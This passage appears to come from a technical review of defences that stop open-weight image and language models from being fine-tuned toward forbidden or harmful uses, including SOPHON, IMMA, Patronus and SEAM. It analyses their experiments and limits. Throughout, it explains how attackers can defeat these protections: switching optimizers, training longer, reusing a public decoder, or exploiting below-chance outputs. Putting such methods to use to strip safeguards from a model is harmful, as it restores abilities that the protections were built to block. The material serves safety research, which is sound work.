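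A defender who starts from a very confident classifier should therefore get a stronger first push from SOPHON's version. Such classifiers are common. When Pereyra and colleagues trained a standard network on handwritten digits without penalizing confidence, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. SOPHON's version also works better in the opposite case, where the true class has become too improbable. At $p = 0.01$, it raises the logit by 0.09, while the entropy objective raises it by only 0.02.

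### The main test

For their main experiment, Deng and colleagues used CAFormer, an image model with 53.9 million parameters. They trained it on ImageNette, ten fairly easy classes from the ImageNet photograph collection, and made CIFAR-10 the forbidden domain. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

SOPHON split CIFAR-10's training images evenly between the defender and the attacker. The attacker trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, using Momentum by default, a form of gradient descent that carries part of each step over into the next. SOPHON tested three versions of the attack, ran each experiment five times, and applied the same attacks to the original model and one protected by non-transferable learning.

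| Starting model | ImageNette, before attack | CIFAR-10, all layers trained | CIFAR-10, new last layer trained alone | CIFAR-10, new last layer, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6% | 84.8% | 44.5% | 85.1% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% | 56.2% | 86.7% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 13.3% |

A network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, so the SOPHON model did much worse than one with no pretraining, at least for 20 epochs of this attack. The older method gave no lasting protection and harmed the original task more than SOPHON did.

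SOPHON lowers accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%, a larger loss than it looks. On a test set of 500 images, that means 19 mistakes instead of 2. ImageNette is also an easy task, so this result doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose on a harder one.

Some details of the setup are unclear. The paper reports 5,000 training steps, which fits 20 passes through all of CIFAR-10 rather than half of it, so the attacker may have trained on some of the defender's images. The 62.7% for training from scratch also matches a run at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, whereas the default of $10^{-4}$ gave 54.9%. Neither point could explain a score as low as 15%. The paper also does not state which of the two losses produced the main results. It was probably inverse cross-entropy, because the default learning rates match the example settings for that loss in Deng and colleagues' released code.

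### Other domains and architectures

Deng and colleagues also tested the same CAFormer model with four other forbidden datasets. CINIC and STL contain images of objects similar to those in CIFAR-10, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed digits. The table gives accuracy on the forbidden data after 20 epochs of training.

| Forbidden domain | From scratch | Original model | SOPHON |
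|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% |
| CINIC | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% |
| STL | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% |

Accuracy on ImageNette stayed between 96.2% and 97.8%. The MNIST result is an impressive example of blocked learning, but it offers almost no protection. A network trained from scratch got 87.5% of the digits right after one epoch, so an attacker would train a new network instead.

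The SVHN score probably doesn't show a partial failure, though it looks like one. It was 19.6% at every measurement from the first epoch to the last, which is the share of 1s among SVHN's test images. On MNIST, the score was 11.3% for most of the attack, again about the share of 1s. The attacked model most likely answered "1" to every image, in which case it had learned only which answer is most common.

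SOPHON also worked on four older architectures when CIFAR-10 was the forbidden domain. After 20 epochs, the attacker reached 16.7% accuracy with ResNet-50, 11.9% with ResNet-34, 12.0% with ResNet-18 and 18.0% with VGG. Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models can better reconcile the two objectives, since accuracy on ImageNette after protection roughly followed model size, from 91.2% for VGG to 96.2% for CAFormer. But the unprotected models ranked in the same order, and protection lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points in all five, so there is little evidence that size helps. The ResNet-18 result is also weak evidence of protection, because pretraining gave the attacker no advantage. The original model reached 71.5% on CIFAR-10, and a network trained from scratch reached 72.1%.

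### When the attacker keeps going

The default attack used one of the optimizers that SOPHON resists best. When Deng and colleagues tried five optimizers, accuracy stayed near 10% for all 20 epochs with Momentum and a close relative, Nesterov. The three that adapt their step sizes did better, averaging 22.2% for Adagrad, 50.2% for Adam and 56.4% for Adadelta, and the scores were still rising.

Deng and colleagues then extended these three attacks by 30 epochs. Adadelta finished at 78.8% and Adam at 75.6%, both above training from scratch. The researchers describe this as a gain of 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points over training from scratch for ten times the effort, since the attacks took 40 to 50 epochs and training from scratch took 3 or 4. This comparison makes the defence look stronger than it is. Training from scratch had almost levelled off by the fifth epoch, so an attacker could not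 have gained those extra points by training a new network for longer, and 50 epochs on a dataset of small images takes little time on a modern GPU. The defence did still hinder the attacker, as the original model had reached 87.3% with Adadelta and 89.9% with Adam after only 20 epochs.

Fine-tuning with Adam succeeded even though SOPHON had used Adam in every simulated attack, each of which lasted only 50 steps. In the real attack, accuracy was still 10.0% after 10 epochs, or about 2,500 steps, but it rose to 23.2% after 15 epochs and 50.2% after 20. Deng and colleagues describe SOPHON as trapping the model in a local optimum, a region of parameter space that small steps do not easily leave. The model stayed there for far longer than the simulated attacks lasted but eventually left, which is weak resistance as defined in the background section.

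Adagrad averaged 49.8% after the extension, with a standard deviation of 32 points across the five runs, so at least one run must have passed 60% while others presumably stayed low. Results also varied widely with Momentum at the highest learning rate, $10^{-2}$. After the ordinary 20 epochs, the protected model averaged 39.2% and the original 41.9%, both with standard deviations above 30 points. Deng and colleagues set this learning rate aside as too large for fine-tuning, and it was unreliable for both models. But an attacker doesn't need reliability, because they can repeat the attack with different random seeds and keep the best result.

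Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, raised two concerns in a published summary. Any accuracy above that of training from scratch is a partial success for the attacker, and it was unclear to them how the results would carry over to untested domains and training methods. Deng and colleagues concede the second point. They mention a preliminary experiment in which SOPHON withstood LoRA, but give no figures, and they leave language models to future work. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that SOPHON needed substantial changes to run on a language model. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four related defences, two of them on image classifiers, and found that protection weakened considerably when the real attack differed from the simulated one.

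### Accuracy below chance

In the tests with different learning rates and batch sizes, the protected model often scored about 1% on CIFAR-10. At the default settings, its score fell from 10.0% before fine-tuning to 1.0% after one epoch, was 1.4% after five, and then rose back towards 10%. At the lowest learning rate, its score was still 1.0% after 20 epochs.

A classifier with 1% accuracy may be more useful to an attacker than one with 10%. On a ten-class task, a classifier that has learned nothing about the images will be right about 10% of the time. To be right only 1% of the time, it needs some information about the correct answer in order to avoid it. The uniform loss should not produce this behavior, but inverse cross-entropy would, because it rewards every answer except the right one.

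Deng and colleagues report only accuracy, which leaves open how much an attacker could recover. At a minimum, a prediction of "frog" means that the picture is almost certainly not a frog. Guessing among the other nine classes would then be right 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among all ten. The model's answers must carry at least 0.1 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten equally likely classes. At the other extreme, the model might confuse classes consistently, for example by calling every cat a dog and every dog a horse. Renaming its answers would then give a nearly perfect classifier. The full list of probabilities might reveal more than the top answer does, because if the true class always has the lowest probability, the attacker can pick that class.

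Even weak information like this can be useful in large amounts. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a classifier can learn from labels that each name only one class an item does not belong to. An attacker could in principle collect such labels from the protected model and train a new classifier on them.

MLAC's linear correction guards against the simplest version of this problem. SOPHON has no equivalent, although some of its simulated attacks replace the last layer, which has a similar purpose. In the main test, a new last layer trained on top of the protected model scored only 10.4%, which is somewhat reassuring. But that attack started from the model as released, which scored 10.0%. The scores near 1% appeared after some fine-tuning, and Deng and colleagues did not try replacing the last layer at that stage.

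### An independent test

Hong and colleagues included SOPHON in NTLBench, their benchmark for non-transferable learning. They trained VGG-13, a relatively simple image network, to classify either CIFAR or STL images while blocking the other kind. On average, the SOPHON models scored 69.5% on the permitted images and 24.8% on the forbidden ones. Models with ordinary training averaged 88.2% on the permitted images.

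Hong and colleagues then fine-tuned all the layers on forbidden images, using 10% of the training set for up to 50 epochs. Accuracy on the forbidden images rose to 72.9%, above the 65.7% an ordinary classifier reached without any fine-tuning on them. SOPHON was the only one of the five methods in the benchmark designed to withstand this attack, but it ended with the highest forbidden accuracy. Attackers did not need labels, since SHOT, a technique for adapting a classifier to unlabelled images, raised forbidden accuracy to 56.7%. Fine-tuning on only permitted images raised it to 38.1% with the most effective standard variant.

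These conditions were unfavorable to SOPHON. The benchmark's CIFAR and STL datasets share the same classes, so the model had to recognize objects in one dataset and fail to recognize the same kinds of objects in the other. Hong and colleagues also capped the defensive training at 50 epochs, although they remark that SOPHON needs an extremely high number. The models look undertrained, because further training on a small set of permitted images raised their accuracy on that domain from 69.5% to as much as 83.4%. Fine-tuning on forbidden images overcame the defense, but the results include no undefended model fine-tuned in the same way, so it is unclear how much the defense slowed the attacker.

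## SOPHON for diffusion models: the denial-of-service loss

SOPHON's two losses for classifiers both act on a list of class probabilities. A model that generates images doesn't output class probabilities, so Deng and colleagues wrote a third loss for diffusion models, the type of network used in Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. Training still alternates between suppression and repair.

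### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to find the noise in a noisy image. To make a training example, the software takes an image $x_0$, picks a random step $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes in noise $\epsilon$, random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises, so the first step leaves the image nearly intact and the last leaves nearly pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and returns a prediction $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise. Its loss is the squared error, averaged over many images and steps:

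$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \|\hat\epsilon - \epsilon\|^2$$

Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise $x_T$, and at each step the software subtracts a little of the noise that the network predicts:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\epsilon\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the noise variance for step $t$, $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $\alpha_1$ through $\alpha_t$, and $\sigma_t z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The last step produces an image. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the user's prompt, which steers its predictions.

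### From maximum error to zero prediction

A defender wants the attacked model to predict noise badly on forbidden images, and could try to maximize the squared error. The gradient for one component of the prediction is $2(\hat\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i)$, twice the current error, so it grows as the prediction gets worse. If the predictions were themselves the parameters, a gradient ascent step with learning rate $\eta$ would multiply the error by $1 + 2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the error would grow by 20% at every step and be about 9,100 times its original size after 50 steps.

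This is worse than the same problem in classifiers, where the gradient for a logit never exceeds 1. Deng and colleagues show three failed runs that maximized the squared error. Some produced "not a number", and in one the loss repeatedly jumped to zero.

Their replacement, the denial-of-service loss, is the squared size of the prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DoS}} = \|\hat\epsilon\|^2$$

The defender minimizes this loss on forbidden images after each step of the simulated attack. The loss has gradient $2\hat\epsilon_i$, which vanishes as the prediction goes to zero. In the same toy setting, each step with $\eta = 0.1$ shrinks the prediction by a fifth, so it converges to zero instead of diverging. The published training curve stays stable for 5,000 iterations.

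### What a model that predicts zero can do

Setting $\hat\epsilon = 0$ in the generation step gives

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

The step removes no noise. It divides the existing noise by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, which is less than 1, so the noise grows slightly, and then it adds more. Suppose a component has the value 1.5 near the start of generation, when nearly all of it is noise, and $\beta_t$ is 0.02. Leaving aside the fresh noise, an accurate prediction lowers the value to about 1.485, while a zero prediction raises it to 1.515. Over a standard schedule of 1,000 steps, in which $\beta_t$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, the starting noise would grow about 157-fold, and the user would get static.

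If a model always predicts zero, its training loss is the expected squared error per component, $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_i^2]$, which is exactly 1 for noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Deng and colleagues record a loss of 0.990 on the forbidden images before the attack, so their protected model's predictions on those images are close to zero.

Always predicting zero gives a loss of 1, while always predicting another constant $c$ gives a higher loss, $1 + c^2$, so zero is the best constant guess without seeing the noisy image. The denial-of-service loss therefore resembles SOPHON's uniform loss for classifiers and, like it, should not leak the right answer as inverse cross-entropy can. The results below can also be read on a scale where 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means no use of the image.

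### The experiment with faces

Deng and colleagues pretrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and made human faces the forbidden domain. The faces came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. As in the classifier experiments, the defender and the attacker each received half of the training images. The attacker fine-tuned all the weights.

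| Loss on CelebA | Before | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 15 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | – | 0.614 | 0.511 | 0.483 | 0.479 |
| Undefended model | 0.477 | 0.457 | 0.449 | 0.445 | about 0.445 |
| SOPHON | 0.990 | 0.913 | 0.892 | 0.750 | 0.705 |

After 20 epochs, the protected model was still worse than a new network was after one epoch. By SOPHON's own standard, this is a clear success. In the example pictures, the attacked model can hardly clean up a noisy face. The defence also did limited harm to performance on the original task, raising the loss from 0.478 to 0.500.

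The standard is easy to meet here, though, because pretraining helped the attacker so little. The undefended model ended up only about 0.034 better than a network trained from scratch. An attacker who found the protected model hard to fine-tune could train a new one and lose almost no performance, as with the handwritten digits in the classifier tests. The increase of 0.022 on the original images also looks less trivial compared with that gap.

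The loss is a doubtful measure of the ability the defender wants to block. Before any training on CelebA, the undefended model had a loss of 0.477 on it, about the same as on images like its training data and slightly lower than the loss of the network that trained on faces for 20 epochs. A model trained on CIFAR-100 is unlikely to be able to generate celebrity portraits from pure noise, so the loss probably reflects mostly a general ability to remove noise from images. The example pictures have the same limitation, since they show the models removing noise from real photographs rather than generating new faces. A score for the quality of generated images would have helped, but the paper doesn't report one.

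The attack also didn't run long enough to show where the loss would level off. The protected model's loss fell by 0.045 in the last five epochs. At that rate, it would reach the level of training from scratch in about 25 more epochs, though it might not keep falling that fast. The attacker presumably also used Momentum, the paper's default, rather than Adam, which had eventually overcome the block in the classifiers.

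Deng and colleagues repeated the test with 8,000 training images from FFHQ, a set of faces that vary more in age, ethnicity and background. They report the result only as a chart, in which fine-tuning fails to lower the protected model's loss. They did not test a large text-to-image model or a LoRA attack on any diffusion model, although LoRA is a popular way to teach diffusion models a new style or person.

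### Maximizing the loss in Stable Diffusion

Work on text-to-image models had already begun with the simpler objective. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, set out to "immunize" Stable Diffusion by maximizing the attacker's ordinary training loss after a simulated attack of one step:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi)$$

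The attacker's weights are $\phi$, which may be LoRA matrices or part of the model itself. The defender changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to the image. Unlike SOPHON's loss, this objective has no finite target, and it contains no term to preserve other abilities.

Zheng and Yeh started from copies of Stable Diffusion from which an existing method, ESD, had erased one of ten kinds of object, such as parachutes or churches. They then tried to bring the object back with LoRA and 20 example images. Without IMMA, three epochs raised the share of generated pictures in which an image classifier recognized the object from 1.3% to 45.5%. With IMMA, it rose only to 2.2%. But IMMA also lowered accuracy on the nine other objects from 70.6% to 49.3%, and in the model immunized against garbage trucks, from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation.

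Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the damage with *GIFT*. They also maximize the loss on forbidden images, but they add a term that turns the network's internal representations of those images into noise. They alternate these updates with ordinary training on safe images and do not simulate an attack. When they fine-tuned an ESD model on paintings in Van Gogh's style, it recovered the style by step 100. GIFT prevented this until about step 600. After that, the model produced near-copies of the training pictures but could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. Abdalla and colleagues report that IMMA resisted the attacks better, with attacked models producing pure noise, but did more harm to safe concepts.

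Researchers still use IMMA as a baseline, for instance in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). Li, Wang and colleagues also included it among the four defences in the tests mentioned earlier.

### The zero-noise target in Stable Diffusion

The closest successor to SOPHON's loss is in *Patronus* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team. *Patronus* protected Stable Diffusion 1.4 against fine-tuning on pornography. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the result into pixels. *Patronus* trains the denoising network to predict zero noise on forbidden images even after a simulated attack, as in the denial-of-service loss. It also trains the decoder to turn the compressed form of such images into a blank picture.

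Li, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the denoising network on 200 captioned explicit images and then gave the model prompts designed to produce such content. Its CLIP score, which estimates how well a picture matches its prompt, stayed at around 17.5, close to the 15.7 of a black image. An ESD model reached 32.5 after one training step. Harmless images were almost as good as the original model's, with an FID of 23.6 compared with 23.4. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from a reference set, and lower is better.

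These figures measure image quality, which SOPHON did not, but they do not show that the zero-noise target works by itself. The attacker in that test did not change the decoder, and a decoder that blanks out explicit images would keep the score low whatever the denoising network had learned. The original decoder is public, so anyone can put it back.

A separate test with the original decoder is more informative. Fine-tuning on 3,000 training pairs with Adam or RMSprop, a similar optimizer, brought the denoising loss close to the undefended model's. Li, Pang and colleagues claim that the remaining gap was enough to prevent explicit images. LoRA did much worse, with a loss above 1 at every adapter size from rank 8 to rank 256, which by the calculation above is no better than predicting zero. This is encouraging, but an attacker would also vary the learning rate and the data.

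The full defence began to fail when the attacker used more than 2,000 examples and 500 training steps, and the model occasionally produced explicit images. 500 steps is not many, and this is weak resistance in the sense used earlier. The researchers present the defence as making attacks harder, and estimate that an attacker needs 10 times the data and 25 times the computation that earlier defences required.

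### Forbidden data and related concepts

All these methods need examples of what they forbid. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, points out that restrictions on access to such material make this kind of training difficult. Blocking the permitted concepts that a model could combine into forbidden images is also difficult. In a harmless demonstration, diffusion models trained on separate photographs of blonde people and of people in glasses could generate blonde people in glasses without having seen that combination. A defender would have to stop a model from learning two concepts together while still letting it use each one separately, and the paper describes methods for this as largely unexplored.

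Concepts that remain in the model can also help an attacker restore a deleted one. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, give the example of "skin", which makes "nudity" easier to relearn. Their objective therefore aims to damage the related concepts during the attack. If $\theta'$ are the weights after a simulated attack, $F$ is the forbidden data and $R$ the data to retain, the defender minimizes

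$$-\mathcal{L}(\theta'; F) - \zeta\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta'; R) - \mathcal{L}(\theta; R)\big]$$

The first term raises the attacker's loss on forbidden images, again without limit. The second, weighted by $\zeta$, makes the attack raise the loss on retained images. For one small step with learning rate $\tau$, the expression in brackets is approximately $-\tau\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;F)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;R)$, which is positive when the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. Unlike SOPHON's loss, this objective is therefore partly designed to cause general collapse.

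## SEAM: making harmful and benign gradients oppose each other

Gao and colleagues pushed the gradients for forbidden and permitted data apart indirectly, by rewarding damage after a simulated attack. SEAM puts the angle between the two gradients directly into the loss, without simulating an attack. Wang and colleagues at Stony Brook University designed it for language models and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They aim for general collapse, to the point where a model trained heavily on harmful answers can't write a sentence.

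### What a harmful step does to ordinary abilities

Let $g_h$ be the harmful gradient and $g_b$ the benign gradient. An attacker who takes one step of gradient descent on harmful data moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the movement of the weights, so the loss on ordinary data changes by

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$$

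A dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. It is positive when the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart and negative when they are more than 90.

Take a model with only two weights, a harmful gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1. The attacker's step moves the weights by (−0.2, −0.1) and lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5. Its effect on the benign loss depends on the benign gradient:

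| Benign gradient | Dot product | Cosine of the angle | Change in benign loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | −3 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

If the benign gradient is (1, 2), the attack even improves the model's general abilities. SEAM tries to produce a benign gradient like (−2, 1), so that every harmful step weakens those abilities.

A customer who trains on ordinary data moves the weights by $-\eta g_b$, which changes the harmful loss by the same $-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$. If the gradients oppose each other, ordinary fine-tuning raises the harmful loss. This could help with the problem Qi and colleagues found, where even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals.

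The formula may not hold throughout a real attack, because it describes one small step from the released weights, whereas an attack takes hundreds of steps and the gradients change along the way. SEAM controls the angle between the gradients only at the model's current weights (CTRAP, covered in the next section, looks one simulated step ahead). Zloczower and colleagues see a weakness common to such methods, which is that nothing enforces a trained link between harmful and benign behavior once the weights are public.

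The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while attackers often use Adam, whose first step moves every weight by about the same amount. Suppose the harmful gradient is (4, 1) and the benign gradient is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −2, so a plain gradient descent step on the harmful task would raise the benign loss. Adam's first step would lower both weights about equally, which would lower the benign loss. So it takes experiments to find out whether opposing gradients lead to collapse.

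### The three terms of the loss

SEAM minimizes a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta)$$

The default weights are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The self-destructive term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\|g_h\|\, \|g_b\|}$$

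The double bars stand for the length of a gradient. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are exactly opposite. The dot product would be a worse loss because the defender could lower it without limit just by making opposed gradients longer. The cosine ignores length and can't go below −1, so training has a finite target. But the cosine doesn't control how much damage each harmful step does, since that also depends on the lengths.

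The unlearning term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$, makes the model worse at producing harmful answers before any attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} = -\ln \mathcal{L}_h$$

where $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the usual cross-entropy on a harmful answer. Minimizing this term raises the harmful loss, but the logarithm slows it down. The gradient of the term is $-g_h / \mathcal{L}_h$, so the push is half of $g_h$ when the harmful loss is 2 and a twentieth when it is 20. This eases the runaway problem that Deng and colleagues met when they maximized cross-entropy. It doesn't remove the problem, because the harmful loss has no maximum and the term therefore has no minimum.

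Wang and colleagues say the unlearning term is meant to increase the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needs to reach harmful behavior. If each step damages the model a little, more steps do more damage. The term does not necessarily erase the knowledge behind the harmful answers, though. Like SOPHON's inverse cross-entropy, it pushes the probability of particular outputs below what a model with no knowledge would give them.

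The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$, is the cross-entropy on refusals. Wang and colleagues call it the utility preservation loss, though it trains the model to refuse. As Kuo and colleagues point out, SEAM has no term that directly keeps the loss on ordinary text low. It uses the ordinary data only to compute the benign gradient. But the refusals are fluent English, so a model that has to keep writing them after harmful prompts cannot meet the other two objectives by losing the ability to write coherent text.

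Wang and colleagues removed each term in turn and attacked the resulting models at several learning rates:

| Term removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Self-destructive | Attacks left general abilities largely intact |
| Unlearning | Attacks did less damage to general abilities than with full SEAM |
| Refusal | General abilities were close to chance |

The ablation is consistent with the intended roles of the loss terms. A small amount of refusal training is enough to preserve most of the model's zero-shot performance. Before any attack, the model scored 48.5% with $\alpha$ at a hundredth of its default and 50.9% with $\alpha$ at half its default.

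Wang and colleagues also examined the gradients directly. They computed them for 100 batches of harmful data and 100 batches of ordinary data, using one weight matrix from a middle layer, and plotted them in two dimensions. The two groups overlapped in the undefended model and pointed in opposite directions in the SEAM model. Plots for other parts of the network showed the same pattern. All the plots leave out the axis along which the gradients vary most, because harmful and ordinary gradients already differ along it in every model. The plots therefore show that SEAM changed the gradients, but they don't show the full angle between the two groups.

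### Computing the gradient without a Hessian

To minimize the cosine, the defender needs its gradient with respect to the weights. The cosine itself consists of gradients, so this calculation involves second derivatives. Let $H_h$ and $H_b$ be the Hessians of the harmful and benign losses. By the product rule, the dot product has gradient

$$\nabla (g_h \cdot g_b) = H_h g_b + H_b g_h$$

and the length of the harmful gradient has gradient $H_h g_h / \|g_h\|$, with a matching expression for the benign one. Write $\bar g_h$ and $\bar g_b$ for the two gradients scaled to length 1, and $c$ for their cosine. The quotient rule then gives

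$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{H_h \bar g_b}{\|g_h\|} + \frac{H_b \bar g_h}{\|g_b\|} - c\left(\frac{H_h \bar g_h}{\|g_h\|} + \frac{H_b \bar g_b}{\|g_b\|}\right)$$

Collecting the terms for each Hessian simplifies this to

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{H_h \delta_h}{\|g_h\|} + \frac{H_b \delta_b}{\|g_b\|}, \qquad \delta_h = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_h, \quad \delta_b = \bar g_h - c\,\bar g_b$$

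The vector $\delta_h$ is the benign direction with the part along the harmful gradient removed. In the two-weight example with a cosine of −0.6, it is about (−0.36, 0.72), which is perpendicular to the harmful gradient (2, 1). Rotating the harmful gradient takes a perpendicular change, because a change along its own direction only alters its length. The length of $\delta_h$ is $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is zero when the two gradients are exactly opposed ($c = -1$), so the gradient of the loss vanishes there.

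Every term contains a Hessian. TAR and SOPHON could ignore second derivatives and still have a usable gradient, but here that would leave nothing at all. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the two products, $H_h \delta_h$ and $H_b \delta_b$, without computing either Hessian. A Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. To find its product with $\delta_h$, the defender can shift the weights slightly along $\delta_h$, compute the gradient again, and divide the change by the size of the shift, $\epsilon$:

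$$H_h \delta_h \approx \frac{g_h(\theta + \epsilon \delta_h) - g_h(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Doing the same for the benign loss gives the complete estimate:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\frac{g_h(\theta + \epsilon \delta_h) - g_h(\theta)}{\|g_h\|} + \frac{g_b(\theta + \epsilon \delta_b) - g_b(\theta)}{\|g_b\|}\right]$$

One update therefore requires four ordinary gradients, two at the current weights and two at shifted weights. In Wang and colleagues' timings, SEAM took about three times as long to train as the same method without the self-destructive term, and slightly longer than TAR. The developer does this training once, before release.

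### Choosing the size of the shift

The estimate would be exact if the gradient changed at a constant rate as the weights moved. It doesn't, because the Hessian itself varies from place to place. Let $M_h$ and $M_b$ be upper limits on how fast the two Hessians change near the current weights. Wang and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{M_h}{\|g_h\|} + \frac{M_b}{\|g_b\|}\right) + O(\epsilon^2)$$

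The last part stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\epsilon^2$, so halving a small shift roughly halves the bound. The bound is looser when a gradient is small, as the benign gradient of a well-trained model may be. Nobody knows $M_h$ and $M_b$ for a real language model, so the defender can use the formula to see how the error scales but not to choose the shift.

The bound gets tighter as the shift shrinks, but computers round numbers, so too small a shift can ruin the estimate. Suppose a gradient depends on a single weight as $2 + 5x + 3x^2$, so its true rate of change at $x = 0$ is 5, and the computer keeps three decimal places. A shift of 0.1 changes the gradient from 2 to 2.53, which gives an estimate of 5.3. A shift of 0.01 changes it to 2.050, which gives an estimate of 5.0. With a shift of 0.00001, the gradient rounds back to 2.000 and the estimate is zero.

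The same thing can happen to the weights. A shift with a total length of $10^{-6}$, spread evenly over seven billion weights, would move each one by about $10^{-11}$. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ apart, so most weights of that size would not change. Real gradients are far from evenly spread, but the calculation shows that a shift this small can easily be lost to rounding.

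Wang and colleagues tested shifts from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$, using only the self-destructive term. With the smallest shift, and with shifts of $10^{-2}$ or more, the model either lost general ability before any attack or collapsed less when attacked. They chose $10^{-3}$.

### The tests on Llama-2-7B

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues protected the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The harmful data were 4,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote refusals to the same questions. The ordinary data were 4,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The defensive training took 500 steps.

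The code released with *Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) builds on the code for RepNoise, an earlier defence that turns a model's internal representations of harmful text into noise.

The standard attack trained all the weights for 250 steps on 1,000 other BeaverTails examples, using the AdamW optimizer. Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate and repeated each attack with 20 random seeds. The table gives the average scores in percent. Guessing would give a zero-shot score of about 25%.

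| Learning rate | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, zero-shot | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

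The undefended model became harmful and stayed capable at every learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ up. The SEAM model never became harmful, and at the two highest learning rates it lost almost all the ability that the benchmarks measure. The results varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 1.4 percentage points for the SEAM model. Since the undefended model stayed capable under the same attacks, the defence must have caused the collapse.

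The collapse is abrupt. Raising the learning rate by a quarter, from $8 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1 \times 10^{-4}$, drops the zero-shot score from 39.3% to chance. In the published samples, the model attacked at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ still refused harmful questions in polite, complete sentences. At $1 \times 10^{-4}$ it produced strings of punctuation and words such as "to", "the" and "a".

Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on models protected by six other methods, including TAR and RepNoise. Most of those models became much more harmful at learning rates of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ and above, with little loss of general ability.

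### Resistance without collapse

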